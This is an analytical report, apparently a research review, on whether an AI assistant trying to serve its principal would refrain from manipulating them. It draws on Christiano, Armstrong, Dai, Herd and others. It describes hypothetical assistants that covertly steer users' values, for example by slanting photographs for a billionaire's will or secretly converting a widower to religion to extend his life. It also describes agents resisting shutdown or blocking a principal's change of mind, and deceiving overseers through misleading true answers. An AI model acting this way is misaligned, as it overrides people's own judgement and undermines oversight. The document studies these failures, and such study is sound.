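# Would an AI assistant that is trying to do what its principal wants refrain from manipulating that principal?

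## The claim and what its terms mean

An AI assistant is a program that does things on someone's behalf, such as answering questions, drafting letters or carrying out long tasks by itself. Its principal is the person whose wants or instructions it serves, a term economists use for anyone who hands a task to an agent. An assistant is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants, whether or not it succeeds. This report examines the claim that an intent-aligned assistant would not manipulate its principal. Some researchers think such an assistant would need no separate rule against manipulation. They reason that people don't want others to manipulate them, so an assistant that is trying to do what its principal wants would refrain.

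The claim matters because many proposals for safe AI rely on corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let people understand, correct and redirect it without manipulating them to prevent this. If the claim is true, an intent-aligned AI needs no separate rule against manipulation. Otherwise, someone has to define manipulation well enough to forbid it, and researchers have not agreed on a definition.

### Trying to do what someone wants

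Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, defined intent alignment in 2018. In his example, an assistant goes to buy apples because it thinks its principal likes them, but the principal prefers oranges. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what the principal wanted, even though it was wrong about what that was.

Philosophers distinguish two readings of "trying to do what the principal wants". On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), an aligned assistant is trying to get the particular thing the principal wants, which is oranges, so the assistant that buys apples is not aligned. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), the assistant's aim is to do whatever the principal wants, and apples are only its current guess at what that is. Christiano meant the *de dicto* reading. If such an assistant learns that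 the principal wants oranges, it will buy oranges instead, still with the same aim. It also has a reason to find out what the principal wants. Whether it should stop and ask depends on how much the choice matters to the principal, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be, and it can misjudge this too.

So an aligned assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or notice a side effect without realising that the principal would mind. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but, on this definition, not a more aligned one.

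Christiano admitted that both halves of the definition, "trying" and "what the principal wants", are imprecise, and he thought the second was worse. Even "trying" is hard to define. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Alignment of Language Agents* that nobody knows how to define an AI system's intent mathematically, and that asking the system what it intends won't settle the matter because we wouldn't know whether to trust its answer.

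### Two arguments that such an assistant would not manipulate

Christiano had argued for something close to the claim a year earlier, in *Corrigibility* (2017). His argument is about "act-based agents", which serve their user's short-term preferences instead of working out the user's long-term goals and pursuing those. His article *Act based agents*, on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates the difference with a machine choosing a chess move. Its user might want to castle, to keep the bishop, to win, to bring the research team respect by winning, and to have a fulfilling life. An act-based agent serves the preferences near the start of that list. Christiano calls such preferences "narrow", though he concedes that he can't say exactly what makes a preference narrow.

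People's short-term preferences include preferences about the agent itself. They want it to turn off when they press the off button and not to lie to them. An agent that serves their short-term preferences therefore serves these too, without being separately designed to. If people are on average unhappy with how far it lets them correct it, then by definition it has misread their short-term preferences.

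The answer then depends on how likely a misreading is, and Christiano thinks it is unlikely. An agent doesn't need an accurate model of someone to predict that they would object to a lie. If it is considering an action precisely because the action is manipulative, it shouldn't be hard to predict that the user would say no. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had suggested that this only looks easy from a human point of view. Christiano replies that judging whether a described plan misleads someone is much easier than inventing a strategically deceptive plan. An agent clever enough to invent such a plan should be able to judge whether it misleads, and should get better at judging as it gets smarter.

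He contrasts this with an agent that shares its user's long-term values and accepts correction only because correction serves those values. If that agent's values diverge slightly from the user's, the two become adversaries and the agent loses its reason to be honest. In his version, the agent is honest because the user wants honesty now, so he expects its honesty to survive errors elsewhere. His argument mostly covers situations like those the agent met in training. He sets aside the problem that a learned predictor of human objections may fail in unfamiliar ones.

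The argument is more convincing for an action the assistant chooses *because* it manipulates than for one it chooses for some other reason, such as the principal's health, that also happens to work by bypassing the principal's judgement. This limitation matters for several of the later cases.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, restates the idea to show where the protection comes from. Following the researcher Abram Demski, he compares two designs. An agent that maximises the rating a human will give has a reason to deceive the human into giving a high one. If the agent instead submits its plans to the human as he is now, before any tampering, "brainwash the human" will get a low rating. Byrnes thinks people sometimes work like the second design. A man who admires an honest friend would love the friend's approval but won't trick him to get it,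 because he imagines the friend being appalled by the plan. Byrnes acknowledges that no real person can inspect billions of plans, so the agent needs a learned model of the person, which may judge plans differently from the person himself. The model is also limited to what the person knows, which is a problem if a plan involves physics that nobody has heard of.

The alignment researcher Seth Herd reaches the same conclusion by a different route. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), he proposes that the first artificial general intelligence should have the central goal of following its principal's instructions as the principal meant them, and of checking when in doubt. His model is a good employee who is certain that the boss, deep down, wants a vacation, but still won't arrange cover for the month without asking.

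Herd describes such a goal as a pointer. It works like the address of a house, which stays the same when new people move in. Take an assistant whose goal is world peace. If its principal loses interest in world peace, the assistant stands to lose something, so it has a motive to keep the principal interested. Now take an assistant whose goal is whatever its principal currently wants. When the principal's wants change, what the assistant works towards changes with them, and by its own lights it has lost nothing. Herd concludes that it has no clear incentive to change those wants. He adds Christiano's point on top: the principal always wants not to be manipulated, and that want probably counts for more than any particular errand. (He would also have the principal say so in an explicit instruction.)

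A critic answered Herd that a system which optimises for whatever the pointer picks out could still gain by moving the pointer. For example, an assistant that cares about how fully it satisfies the principal could gain by giving the principal wants that are easier to satisfy. The critic also thought that Herd had assumed the hard part was already done, because he started with an assistant that has exactly the right goal, and that the difficulty is preventing manipulation by an assistant whose goal is slightly off.

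Herd himself warned in 2024 that an agent which took instruction-following to an extreme might manipulate its principal into scenarios it preferred. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he adds that current training rewards a system for fulfilling the *last* instruction. If that instruction was to fetch coffee, the agent has a reason to keep its principal from changing their mind. An agent that values the next instruction instead has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't follow instructions once it is off. Herd suggests a ranked list of standing orders with shutdown at the top, though he says this feels like a clumsy hack. The pointer argument therefore covers only an assistant that keeps following its principal's wants as they change, and ordinary training may well produce one that keeps pursuing what its principal used to want.

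### Four premises

Put together, the two arguments need four premises:

1. The assistant is trying to do what the principal wants.
2. The principal does not want the assistant to manipulate them.
3. The assistant can tell what the principal would count as manipulation.
4. No other want of the principal's outweighs this one.

If all four premises hold, the assistant has a reason not to manipulate its principal and no stronger reason to do so. But each premise can fail separately.

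The claim is only about assistants that satisfy Premise 1. A chatbot that flatters its users to keep them subscribed has a rival goal, meaning an aim of its own that differs from doing what the principal wants. Its flattery is a reason to worry about chatbots, but it does not refute the claim unless there is some reason to think the chatbot was intent-aligned.

Premises 2 and 4 both assume that what the principal wants is consistent enough for an assistant to consult. *Intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025) argues that it isn't, because a single person has conflicting urges that any assistant has to resolve somehow. On this account, the assistant must either work out what the person would want on full reflection, which is far more ambitious than doing what they ask, or at some point resolve a conflict the wrong way. Herd replied that by intent alignment he means only personal, short-term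 intent, roughly following instructions as the person meant them. That answers the objection for much everyday assistance, but it helps less with manipulation, because a person's wants can conflict even at a single moment. Someone may want to stop smoking and also want nobody to manipulate their feelings about it. Premise 4 gets the least support from Christiano's and Herd's arguments. Christiano's shows that the principal wants not to be manipulated and that this is easy to predict. Herd's ranks that want highly, but "probably more important" leaves room for exceptions.

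### What counts as manipulation

Premise 3 requires the assistant to recognise manipulation, which philosophers have trouble defining. As a working definition, manipulation is influencing someone's beliefs, wants or choices by means such as trickery, pressure or bypassing their judgement. It contrasts with counsel, which is the kind of influence people welcome, such as informing, explaining and advising. The boundary between the two is disputed.

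In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort existing definitions of manipulation by four features and find problems with all of them.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. But it may never act on that incentive, and there is a tiny chance that a system with random settings would behave manipulatively without one.

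A system has *intent* if it makes sense to see it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation without it would also count accidents, such as something a system did once while trying out actions at random.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. If the person knows about the influence, it is persuasion when they meaningfully assent and coercion when they don't. It is less clear what the person must be unaware of. It could be the system's methods, how it was trained, or that a system is involved at all.

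*Harm* means that the influence leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been. Judging this requires a view of how the person would have changed without the system, and of which changes are bad. For example, making organ donation the default on registration forms greatly increases registrations, largely because people don't bother to opt out. Some would call that beneficial manipulation, and others would say that bypassing people's deliberation is itself the harm.

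The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives a clear case in which Irving wants Tonya to do one thing when she might do another. One of his tactics, commonly called gaslighting, is to make her doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his advice. The tactic is planned and benefits Irving, works only while Tonya doesn't see what he is doing, and leaves her trusting herself less. Kenton and colleagues replace Irving with a language agent, and the tactic still counts as manipulation.

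Graphic warnings about smoking are a borderline case. Most smokers learn nothing new from a photograph of a diseased lung, and it works by frightening them, so in a sense it bypasses their reasoning. Yet nobody hides its purpose, and it may save the smoker's life. Carroll and colleagues say it does not unambiguously seem manipulative. An assistant that showed such a picture to a principal who had asked for help with quitting would look more like a counsellor than a manipulator. If the principal had asked only where to buy cigarettes, people would disagree about whether showing the picture was manipulative.

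How hard the claim is to satisfy depends on the definition of manipulation. Kenton and colleagues call a system's communication manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the system, judged by the system's own objective, and does so because the message bypassed their deliberation, gave them a faulty mental state or put them under pressure. This definition requires neither intent nor harm, and they accept that it is broad enough to include a sad story or a joke. Because an intent-aligned assistant's objective is to serve its principal, even frightening the principal into doing something good for them can count as manipulation. A definition that required both intent and harm would not count it.

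### Motivation and competence

An assistant that manipulates its principal may have been trying to do something other than what the principal wanted, which is a failure of motivation, or it may have been trying to serve the principal without realising that the principal would object, which is a failure of competence. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, recommended dividing the whole problem of AI safety into motivation and competence. He argued that motivation is the urgent part, since a well-meaning system can blunder but seems much less likely to cause a catastrophe. Kenton and colleagues express the same hope when they write that an intent-aligned agent will go wrong "by mistake, rather than out of malice".

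Premise 1 fails when the assistant lacks the right motivation, and premise 3 fails when it lacks competence. Failures of premises 2 and 4 don't fit either description well. A well-motivated assistant could understand a principal correctly and still manipulate them, if the principal wants something else more than they want to be free of manipulation.

Wei Dai doubts that the urgent problems are all problems of motivation. He objected that the division makes some crucial problems sound less important by classing them as "competence", including helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. He also thought an aligned assistant could corrupt its principal's values unintentionally. Machine-learning systems give absurd answers to inputs unlike their training data, and Dai saw no reason why human values should be more reliable. An assistant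 that searches hard for ways to improve someone's life might in effect be searching for the inputs on which that person's values break down. Or it might produce a moral argument that is wrong and extremely persuasive because the person sincerely asked for one.

Shah answered that a well-motivated system would easily see that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai agreed that this is easy to see but replied that helping is hard, and that nobody can tell which actions are high-impact without already knowing a fair amount about what matters. Christiano conceded that he should not have used a definition to suggest that the other problems were less urgent, and that it wasn't obvious alignment should come before them.

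Dai's doubt is especially serious for manipulation, because manipulation can keep the principal from noticing the assistant's mistake. A principal who wants oranges and gets apples will complain, and the assistant will learn from the complaint. But if the assistant has talked the principal into preferring apples, the principal will have no reason to complain, so the assistant won't be corrected.

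## The valet who chooses photographs for a billionaire's will

Many jobs require an assistant to choose what its principal will see, so the assistant cannot avoid changing the principal's preferences by keeping out of the principal's deliberations. In *The limits of corrigibility*, for example, Stuart Armstrong (2018) asks the reader to imagine being valet to an ageing billionaire who is writing his will and has to split his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire wants to look through the family photo albums while he decides, and he sends the valet to fetch them.

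The billionaire won't have time to look at all the photographs. The valet could change what he remembers, and so who gets the money, by putting charming or unflattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. Armstrong calls this clearly manipulative. It would be much better to bring a representative selection of the photographs. Better still, the valet could ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on, and then bring a representative selection of the relevant ones.

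The valet can't follow an instruction not to influence the billionaire, though, because some photograph has to be on top. Even if he carries in the albums unsorted, the billionaire will see whichever years happen to come first. The most the valet can do is choose the photographs for good reasons.

Armstrong was criticizing Christiano's plan for building corrigible AI. But the valet in his example is trying to help the billionaire and keep him in control, so the example also tests the claim that an assistant trying to do what its principal wants would not manipulate them. The example assumes premise 1 and gives a reason to doubt premise 3, that the assistant can tell what the principal would count as manipulation.

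### Three complications

In the first, the billionaire says he cares only about whether his grandnephews were kind and considerate. The valet knows that he also values flattery. Gentle coaxing would get him to admit it, and then the valet could openly choose photographs that show both kindness and flattery. Should the valet coax him? If he doesn't, or if it fails, should he let flattery affect the selection anyway? Armstrong then supposes that only a very manipulative conversation would produce the admission. The valet must then either manipulate the billionaire to serve what he really values or serve an account of his values that the valet believes to be false.

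In the second case, the billionaire is growing senile. He partly knows this, and he asks the valet to help him decide as he would have in his prime. But he denies how far the decline has gone, and his picture of himself in his prime is seriously wrong. The valet could try to keep in control the present man, the man he used to be, or the man he imagines he used to be. Armstrong notes that a billionaire with a sound mind but violent mood swings would raise a similar difficulty.

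The third case is the hardest. The billionaire has decided to leave his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. He wants the valet to teach him and then help him choose. The valet could steer him towards effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good), focus him on administrative costs, appeal to his emotions, or emphasise the needs of people like him. He could stress health, animals or economic development. The billionaire's present values are so undeveloped that all of these approaches fit them, and each would leave him a somewhat different person with a different favourite charity.

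### Does the valet need to know the billionaire's true values?

No list of forbidden methods, however long, would cover every way an AI could manipulate the billionaire. Armstrong lists tricking people, abusing them emotionally, giving them slanted or false information, and threatening them. He finds it very plausible that an AI could learn from examples to avoid these. But if it could convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable hour of conversation, it could steer the billionaire to any conclusion without using a forbidden method.

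Armstrong concludes that one has to judge the assistant by outcomes, comparing what it has made the person do, believe or value with some idealised version of what the person should have done, believed or valued. To make this comparison, the assistant has to know the person's true values. Armstrong writes R for the billionaire's true reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is by his values. For an assistant that knows R, being corrigible just means respecting R and not guiding the billionaire away from it. Armstrong then asks why the assistant shouldn't maximise R directly.

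Armstrong allows that the assistant might not have to work out the billionaire's values fully. It might work out a range of acceptable outcomes and aim to land somewhere inside it. Or it might work out that the billionaire should value "what's hidden in this safe" without knowing what the safe contains. It would then know how his values depend on a piece of evidence, but not what the evidence is. Armstrong thinks that even then the assistant would have to do almost all the work of establishing human values.

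Armstrong is right about the list of methods, because such a list describes how influence looks from outside, and a skilled enough persuader will find a form that looks harmless. His step from there to R is weaker, because it assumes that we can judge influence only by its methods and outcomes. The good valet in his own example brings a fair cross-section of the photographs without knowing which grandnephew ought to inherit. The valet only needs to know what the billionaire would consider a fair selection, which is far less than knowing R.

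The charity case is harder to answer this way. The considerations that bear on what makes a charity good can't be counted as photographs can, so it isn't clear what a representative sample of them would be. Still, the billionaire may have views about how he should be taught even if he has none about charities. For example, he might want to hear where the experts disagree before he hears any sad stories. An assistant can respect that without knowing which charity he will choose. If he has no views about teaching either, the assistant has to rely on its own, and Armstrong's argument still applies.

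A human valet can't tell which album would favour which grandnephew, but an assistant that could predict this would be in a more awkward position, because it would know who was going to inherit when it handed one over. It could still ignore its prediction and choose on other grounds, such as which album is more complete. That would largely keep the decision the billionaire's, but when two selections are equally fair by all his standards, any way of choosing between them also determines who inherits.

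A billionaire who asks to see the albums presumably wants to make the decision himself. A valet who maximised R directly by writing the will for him would take that decision away, even if the will was correct. The valet might also be wrong about R, and then the billionaire's own decision is the only check on the mistake.

Towards the end of *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong lists some partial protections: making an AI indifferent to certain results so that it has no motive to manipulate people towards them, detecting when it is rigging what it learns about their preferences, training it to give informative answers, and using other AIs to expose a plan's hidden drawbacks. At best, he says, these turn the manipulation into a random walk, in which the AI still changes people's values but in no chosen direction. He would use such AIs as advisers while people work out what a more powerful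 system should aim at. For the billionaire, a random walk would be an improvement. His money might still go to the wrong grandnephew, but nobody would have arranged it, and most people would hesitate to call undirected influence manipulation.

### Asking the assistant what it is trying to achieve

Christiano conceded in his reply to Armstrong that nobody had yet defined corrigibility precisely or found a training method that would ensure it. But he thought the pleasant conversation was less of a problem than it looked. Suppose his AI talks to him to make him value X. If someone asked him whether he wanted his AI to try to make him value X without his knowing, he would say no, however much he was enjoying the conversation. He rejected the choice between surface behaviour and long-term outcomes, since one can instead ask what the AI is trying to achieve, or how some idealised process of deliberation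 would judge its actions.

He also proposed that the user check by asking the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it says it is trying to get the user to believe X, the user replies that it must have misunderstood, that influencing the user's beliefs in ways they don't currently endorse is bad, and that it should be cautious about doing so. The AI then changes its behaviour. It could instead lie or ignore the user, but either would be a more brazen failure than the original one. If its answer is misleading, the user can ask related questions until they notice an inconsistency. To prevent that, the AI would have to construct a consistent set of lies, which would be even more brazen and require more sophisticated scheming.

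Christiano thought that after enough such questions, people could tell by experiment whether the AI was behaving corrigibly or elaborately deceiving them. He liked this as the start of a definition because it comes with a concrete test and because he saw no unclear cases between the two possibilities. He added that the definition could be reasonable even if people rarely ran the test.

The test works well on the albums. If the valet put one grandnephew on top because he hopes for a favour from him, he must confess or lie when asked why. The test also gives an answer about flattery. The honest valet says he chose the pictures because he thinks the billionaire values flattery. The billionaire denies it and tells him to stick to kindness, and the valet does. This keeps the billionaire in control, but the valet is then acting on the billionaire's mistaken view of himself. With the senile billionaire,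 questioning would reveal the disagreement about his younger self without settling which of them should prevail.

Armstrong thought this was the best version of corrigibility he had seen, but he had two objections. It doesn't help much where the AI has to determine the person's preferences, as in the charity case. It also relies heavily on the AI informing the person successfully, and misleading people with true answers is trivially easy. A scheming valet, if asked his purpose, could say he was helping the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, and that "wouldn't even be a lie". Armstrong had some hope that researchers could train AIs to give accurate and informative answers.

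His second objection is serious for anybody trying to find out whether an assistant has a rival goal, but it weakens the claim less, because the claim concerns an assistant without one. A valet who is trying to do what the billionaire wants has no reason to use a technicality to avoid a question, since the billionaire plainly wants a straight answer. He can learn from the questions that he has misjudged what the billionaire would object to. But the billionaire has to think of asking, and few people would ask about the order of the photographs.

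In a related reply, Shah said he thought Armstrong was assuming that a safety property has to be about the outcomes of an AI's actions, whereas corrigibility in Christiano's sense is also about the motives behind them. Shah described a corrigible AI as one that wants to help people and is competent enough to know that one good way to help is to let them understand its true reasoning, and that it could be wrong about what they value. On this view, almost any of the lessons about charity is acceptable if the AI has no ulterior motive. It can bring up administrative costs because it has noticed that the billionaire is very frugal, but it would be incorrigible to steer him towards them because that would make the charities easier for it to evaluate.

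Shah thought the problem of defining and testing an AI's motives looked tractable. He expected that people could train an AI in a way that gave them high confidence, though not proof, that it was trying to help.

If manipulation requires an ulterior motive, the claim is true almost by definition, since an intent-aligned assistant has none. A definition like Kenton and colleagues', which doesn't require intent, leaves the question open. An assistant that talks about overheads because it knows a frugal man will find them convincing may be respecting his values or exploiting a weakness, and its goodwill doesn't settle which. Shah himself seems to have thought goodwill might not be enough, since he added that the AI would ideally list all the approaches it thinks would convince the billionaire and ask which he would endorse. This is good practice, though the assistant still decides what goes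 on the list.

### An honest adviser with a bias

Dai offered a case in which the AI has good motives and answers honestly. The AI tells Christiano that it would like to discuss whether he should value X. It explains that he doesn't now, that he probably should according to its best understanding of moral philosophy, and that the question will matter soon. It offers to set aside time to go through the most important arguments on both sides so that he can decide for himself.

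Dai stipulates that the AI is doing exactly what it says. But its grasp of moral philosophy is biased, so it gives some types of argument too much weight and others too little. It also works hard to make its arguments easy to understand, which has the side effect of making them very convincing. The user can ask all the questions he likes, get an honest answer to every one, find nothing wrong, and come away believing in a mistaken X. Dai adds that the same could happen with a factual belief or a plan of action.

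Asking Christiano's questions would reveal nothing here because the AI has nothing to hide. It also has no ulterior motive for Shah to object to. It is doubtful that the AI has manipulated anyone, since it told the user what it was doing and got his agreement, which most people would call counsel. So if manipulation requires concealment or a bad motive, the case doesn't refute the claim. But it does show that the claim offers less protection than one might have thought, since a principal can end up, without being manipulated, with values he would have rejected if someone had presented the arguments fairly.

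Christiano accepted that this could happen. He said that people who have to answer a moral question in a hurry may get it wrong, whether they think alone or with an AI's help. He wanted an AI that tries to help people in the way they want to be helped, and did not require it to eliminate moral error. Like Shah, he expected a good assistant to be cautious about irreversible steps and about changes to people's values.

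Dai replied that he wanted an AI at least as competent in moral philosophy as in science, technology and persuasion, not an infallible one. He also doubted that people could safely be conservative about their values while every other field was advancing very fast. I think the comparison with persuasion matters most here.

A friend who has muddled ethics and argues poorly does little harm, because people argue back and often win. But an assistant that argues much better than it reasons about ethics will win arguments even when it is wrong.

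### Do small errors correct themselves?

Christiano's optimism depends on the idea of a "basin of attraction". A marble that starts anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the same lowest point, and the bowl is that point's basin. In *Corrigibility* he applies the idea to AIs that help design their successors. Most agents prefer successors that share their own preferences, so an agent that starts with a distorted copy of its principal's preferences will pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the *principal's* preferences. Even if it knows these only approximately, it knows that the principal would want the approximation to improve. Designers therefore only need to get close enough for the errors to shrink. Christiano calls this a simplification, and he grants that some small changes to a mind would throw it out of the basin.

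Armstrong had asked whom the valet should keep in control, and Dai applied that question to this argument. If the AI answers to the original principal, with the beliefs and values he had at the start, there is no basin, because once the AI has talked him into a mistaken X, nothing pushes the AI back towards what he used to believe. If the AI answers to the current principal, there may be a basin, but the AI can move the basin.

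Suppose the billionaire's concern for animals is 3 on a made-up scale from 0 to 10, and the assistant thinks it is 5. If he notices and objects, the assistant lowers its estimate to 3. If its lessons on charity happen to raise his concern to 5, the estimate becomes accurate and he has nothing to object to. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect the gap between his concern and the estimate to close, but it doesn't establish which of the two will change.

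Christiano answered that he definitely meant the current principal, since otherwise there is no basin. He agreed that the AI, the user or anything else in the world can move the basin. The aim is for the AI to change the user's values only in the way the user wants, so that the user is no worse off than if he had reflected normally.

That makes everything depend on how the user wants his values to change, and Dai saw two problems with this. Small errors in the AI's understanding of what the user wants could compound into large changes in his values. The user may also have only a very vague idea of what he wants, like the billionaire who wants to learn about charity. The AI's own tendencies will then largely determine how his values change, and he may end up with values far from those he would have reached by his own reflection.

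Christiano agreed that these were open questions which corrigibility doesn't answer, though he ranked them well below alignment. He also doubted that AI would be unusually disruptive. New kinds of jobs, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religion have changed people's values over the last few centuries without their endorsement, and he thought these changes were plausibly larger than those AI will cause. An aligned AI would at least try to keep such effects small. Dai expected AI to have a much greater effect than any other communications technology, because once superintelligent AIs exist, most or all conversation between people will probably pass through them.

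Later critics have raised other objections to the basin. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen (2025) compares its defenders to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. They will soon fix every leak they can find, but whether the ship survives an ocean storm after ten years of wear depends on faults that the lake never exposes. To fix those, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Gillen expects people to run out of corrections to an AI in the same way once they have fixed the visible problems. The AI can't help much, because it is also guessing how it will behave in conditions it hasn't met.

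One of Gillen's examples applies directly to an assistant that checks its plans against an imagined principal. If the assistant imagines the principal in enough detail to know his blind spots, it can avoid whatever he would notice and still do things he would reject on reflection. Gillen thinks this path to advanced AI is almost certain to fail, but he bases that on a rough estimate from working through possible designs, and he acknowledges that this method could be biased in either direction. His argument is also about AIs that do research and redesign themselves, so it applies less to a valet choosing photographs.

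Dai's later objection concerns faults in the principal. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), he treats the principal and the assistant as a single agent, which may have a distorted version of the principal's true values. This assumes that people can be wrong about their own values. The principal may give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, take no interest in arguments against his moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with him, and a perfectly corrigible assistant would serve all of this. To conclude that the pair will end up with good values, we have to assume a second basin of attraction, around the principal's true values. But if that basin exists, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could benefit from it too, and corrigibility loses much of its advantage.

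One commenter defended Christiano by arguing that mistakes matter most when they become permanent. A corrigible assistant leaves people free to change their minds, while an AI that has learned their values might lock in its best guess. Dai replied that a principal with bad attitudes toward changing his mind could make his mistakes permanent even with a corrigible assistant. He added that people might be able to examine what some kinds of value-learning AI had learned about those attitudes and see that the attitudes weren't safe to rely on.

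## An assistant that converts its user to a religion to keep him alive

Armstrong's valet could not avoid influencing the billionaire, because he had to put some photograph on top, but an assistant can avoid changing its principal's religion. In a 2018 discussion of corrigibility, Dai imagined asking his AI to help him survive. Among other things, the AI converts him to a religion, because it predicts that a church will give him a support group and improve his chances. He never asked for religious instruction, and the AI has no selfish aim.

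The scenario also has an overseer, who teaches the AI what is acceptable by judging its actions. The overseer allows the conversion, and Dai suggested several possible reasons. The overseer may think that religious education is just education, may wrongly believe that Dai thinks so, or may have made some other mistake, such as forgetting to rule out manipulation. Dai thought there was no objective standard for telling manipulation from education or helpful information, so overseers have to rely on their own views or their understanding of the user's views.

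### Which premise fails?

In Dai's account, premise 3 fails because nobody involved recognises what the user would count as manipulation. The overseer's first mistake is about manipulation itself rather than about the user. An overseer who grew up in a church may sincerely regard a year of sermons as education. An AI that learns from that overseer learns where the overseer draws the line between education and manipulation, whereas the claim is about where the principal draws it.

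In a slightly different version of the story, premise 4 fails instead. The AI knows that the user would call this manipulation and object to it, but it also knows how much he wants to live and concludes that living matters more to him. This version is worse for the claim, because a better understanding of the user would not prevent the manipulation.

Dai preferred to call his case a failure of corrigibility. Another participant compared it with an AI that disconnects its own shutdown button. In that participant's view, the AI is following instructions if the user asked it to disconnect the button, but it is incorrigible if it does so because the user asked to be kept safe. The participant found the religious case harder to classify, because the AI interferes with the user's thinking rather than a physical switch, and conceded that the notion of corrigibility might be ill-defined.

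### Does aiming at survival leave everything else open?

Dai was joining an argument about whether an AI that aims at one thing leaves its other effects on a person unconstrained. The argument began with a story about a messiah, a charismatic leader who sincerely tries to help his followers, listens to their criticism and is open about his intentions, but may still lead them somewhere terrible. The story's author thought an AI could do something similar, if less extreme, by always choosing what its user would most approve of at the time. A user who followed a series of suggestions and enthusiastically endorsed each one could end up in a vast number of different places, most of which the author expected to be bad. The author compared the AI's task to keeping an infant alive in the wilderness without aiming at any other effect on the infant, and would have no idea how to do that.

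Christiano replied that an instruction to choose the action most likely to keep the child alive is quite unambiguous and leaves the agent no freedom. He also said that an AI shaping its behaviour to have some effect on the human is practically the central case that corrigibility is meant to exclude, whatever the AI thinks it is doing. Dai pointed out that the action that gave the child the best chance of survival would very likely involve something people could call manipulation, unless the AI deliberately avoided it. Christiano agreed entirely, but added that nobody was proposing such an AI.

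The two sides seem to have had different effects in mind. If the user's taste in music doesn't affect how long he lives, an AI that maximises his survival has no reason to steer it, and any effect it has on his taste is accidental. But the AI believes that his religion does affect how long he lives, so it has a reason to change it. The trouble is that the AI is then shaping his religion to serve a goal that has nothing to do with whether the religion is true.

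One remedy would be an AI that gives people relevant information but has no preference about what they end up wanting. Byrnes considers this in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) and thinks it fits people's intuitions about manipulation well. He rejects it because he wants advanced AI to explain new and unintuitive things to people, and he doubts that it can do this without caring whether they understand. Since beliefs and desires are entangled, an AI that tries hard to shape someone's beliefs is also shaping his desires.

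The remedy looks more promising when applied to a user's religion than to the research advice Byrnes has in mind. An assistant could care whether the user understands what his doctor told him and give no weight to any benefit of making him believe in God.

### Three assistants with the same choice

How an assistant treats its user's wish not to be manipulated can change what it does, as an invented example shows. Martin, a seventy-year-old widower who isn't religious, asks his assistant to help him live longer. The assistant has three plans. It can sign him up for a walking club. It can tell him that it thinks the company of a congregation would be good for his health, and ask whether he would like to visit one. Or it can spend months steering him towards faith without telling him its purpose, saving moving stories about converts for the evenings when he misses his wife.

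Each plan gets one point for every percentage point of the user's chance of being alive in ten years, and loses points if it manipulates him.

| Plan | Chance of being alive in ten years | Score if manipulation costs 8 points | Score if manipulation costs 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking club | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Open suggestion of a congregation | 64% | 64 | 64 |
| Hidden steering into faith | 70% | 62 | 66 |

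The first assistant adds up everything Martin wants, including a penalty for how much he minds being manipulated, and picks the plan with the highest total. Hidden steering gains six percentage points over the best honest plan, so this assistant manipulates him whenever the penalty is below 6. It steers him if the penalty is 4 and makes the open suggestion if it is 8. A large enough gain would outweigh even a penalty of 8. If Martin were very ill and steering would add twenty points, the assistant would steer him.

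Doubt about what counts as manipulation has the same effect as a smaller penalty for it. Suppose the penalty is 8, but the assistant thinks there is only an even chance that its plan counts as manipulation. It then subtracts 4 from the plan's value and steers him.

The second assistant rules out every plan that it classes as manipulation, then picks the best of the rest. It makes the open suggestion even if hidden steering would raise Martin's chance to 99%. It manipulates him only if it misclassifies the steering, which is the mistake in Dai's story. It also needs a rule for doubtful plans. Ruling out only those that are more likely than not to be manipulative will let some manipulation through, but ruling out any plan with a 5% chance of being manipulative may also exclude the open suggestion, since a lonely man might feel some pressure from that.

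The third assistant asks how Martin would judge its plan if he knew about it. It imagines telling him, "I'm going to show you these stories when you are at your loneliest, so that you'll come to believe in God and live longer." If he would say no, it drops the plan. This is a form of the disclosure test, which an influence passes if it would survive the assistant telling the principal about it and its purpose. Developers have since put a version of this test into written rules for deployed assistants. The assistant doesn't need a general definition of manipulation. It only needs to predict how Martin would react to this plan, and Christiano expected this kind of prediction to be easy.

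This assistant can still mispredict Martin's answer, especially if it describes the plan too favorably. He might well agree to "help with finding a community". It must also predict what he would say now, because he may be grateful once he has converted. If Martin would say he'd rather be tricked than dead, this assistant will go ahead, while the second one still won't.

The first and third assistants would always agree if Martin judged plans by adding up weighted pros and cons and the assistants knew his weights. But people don't always judge this way. Martin may not mind manipulation much. He puts up with advertising and a friend's flattery. He might still refuse this plan when he hears of it, because he thinks that whether to trade his independence for a longer life is his decision, and the first assistant has made it for him.

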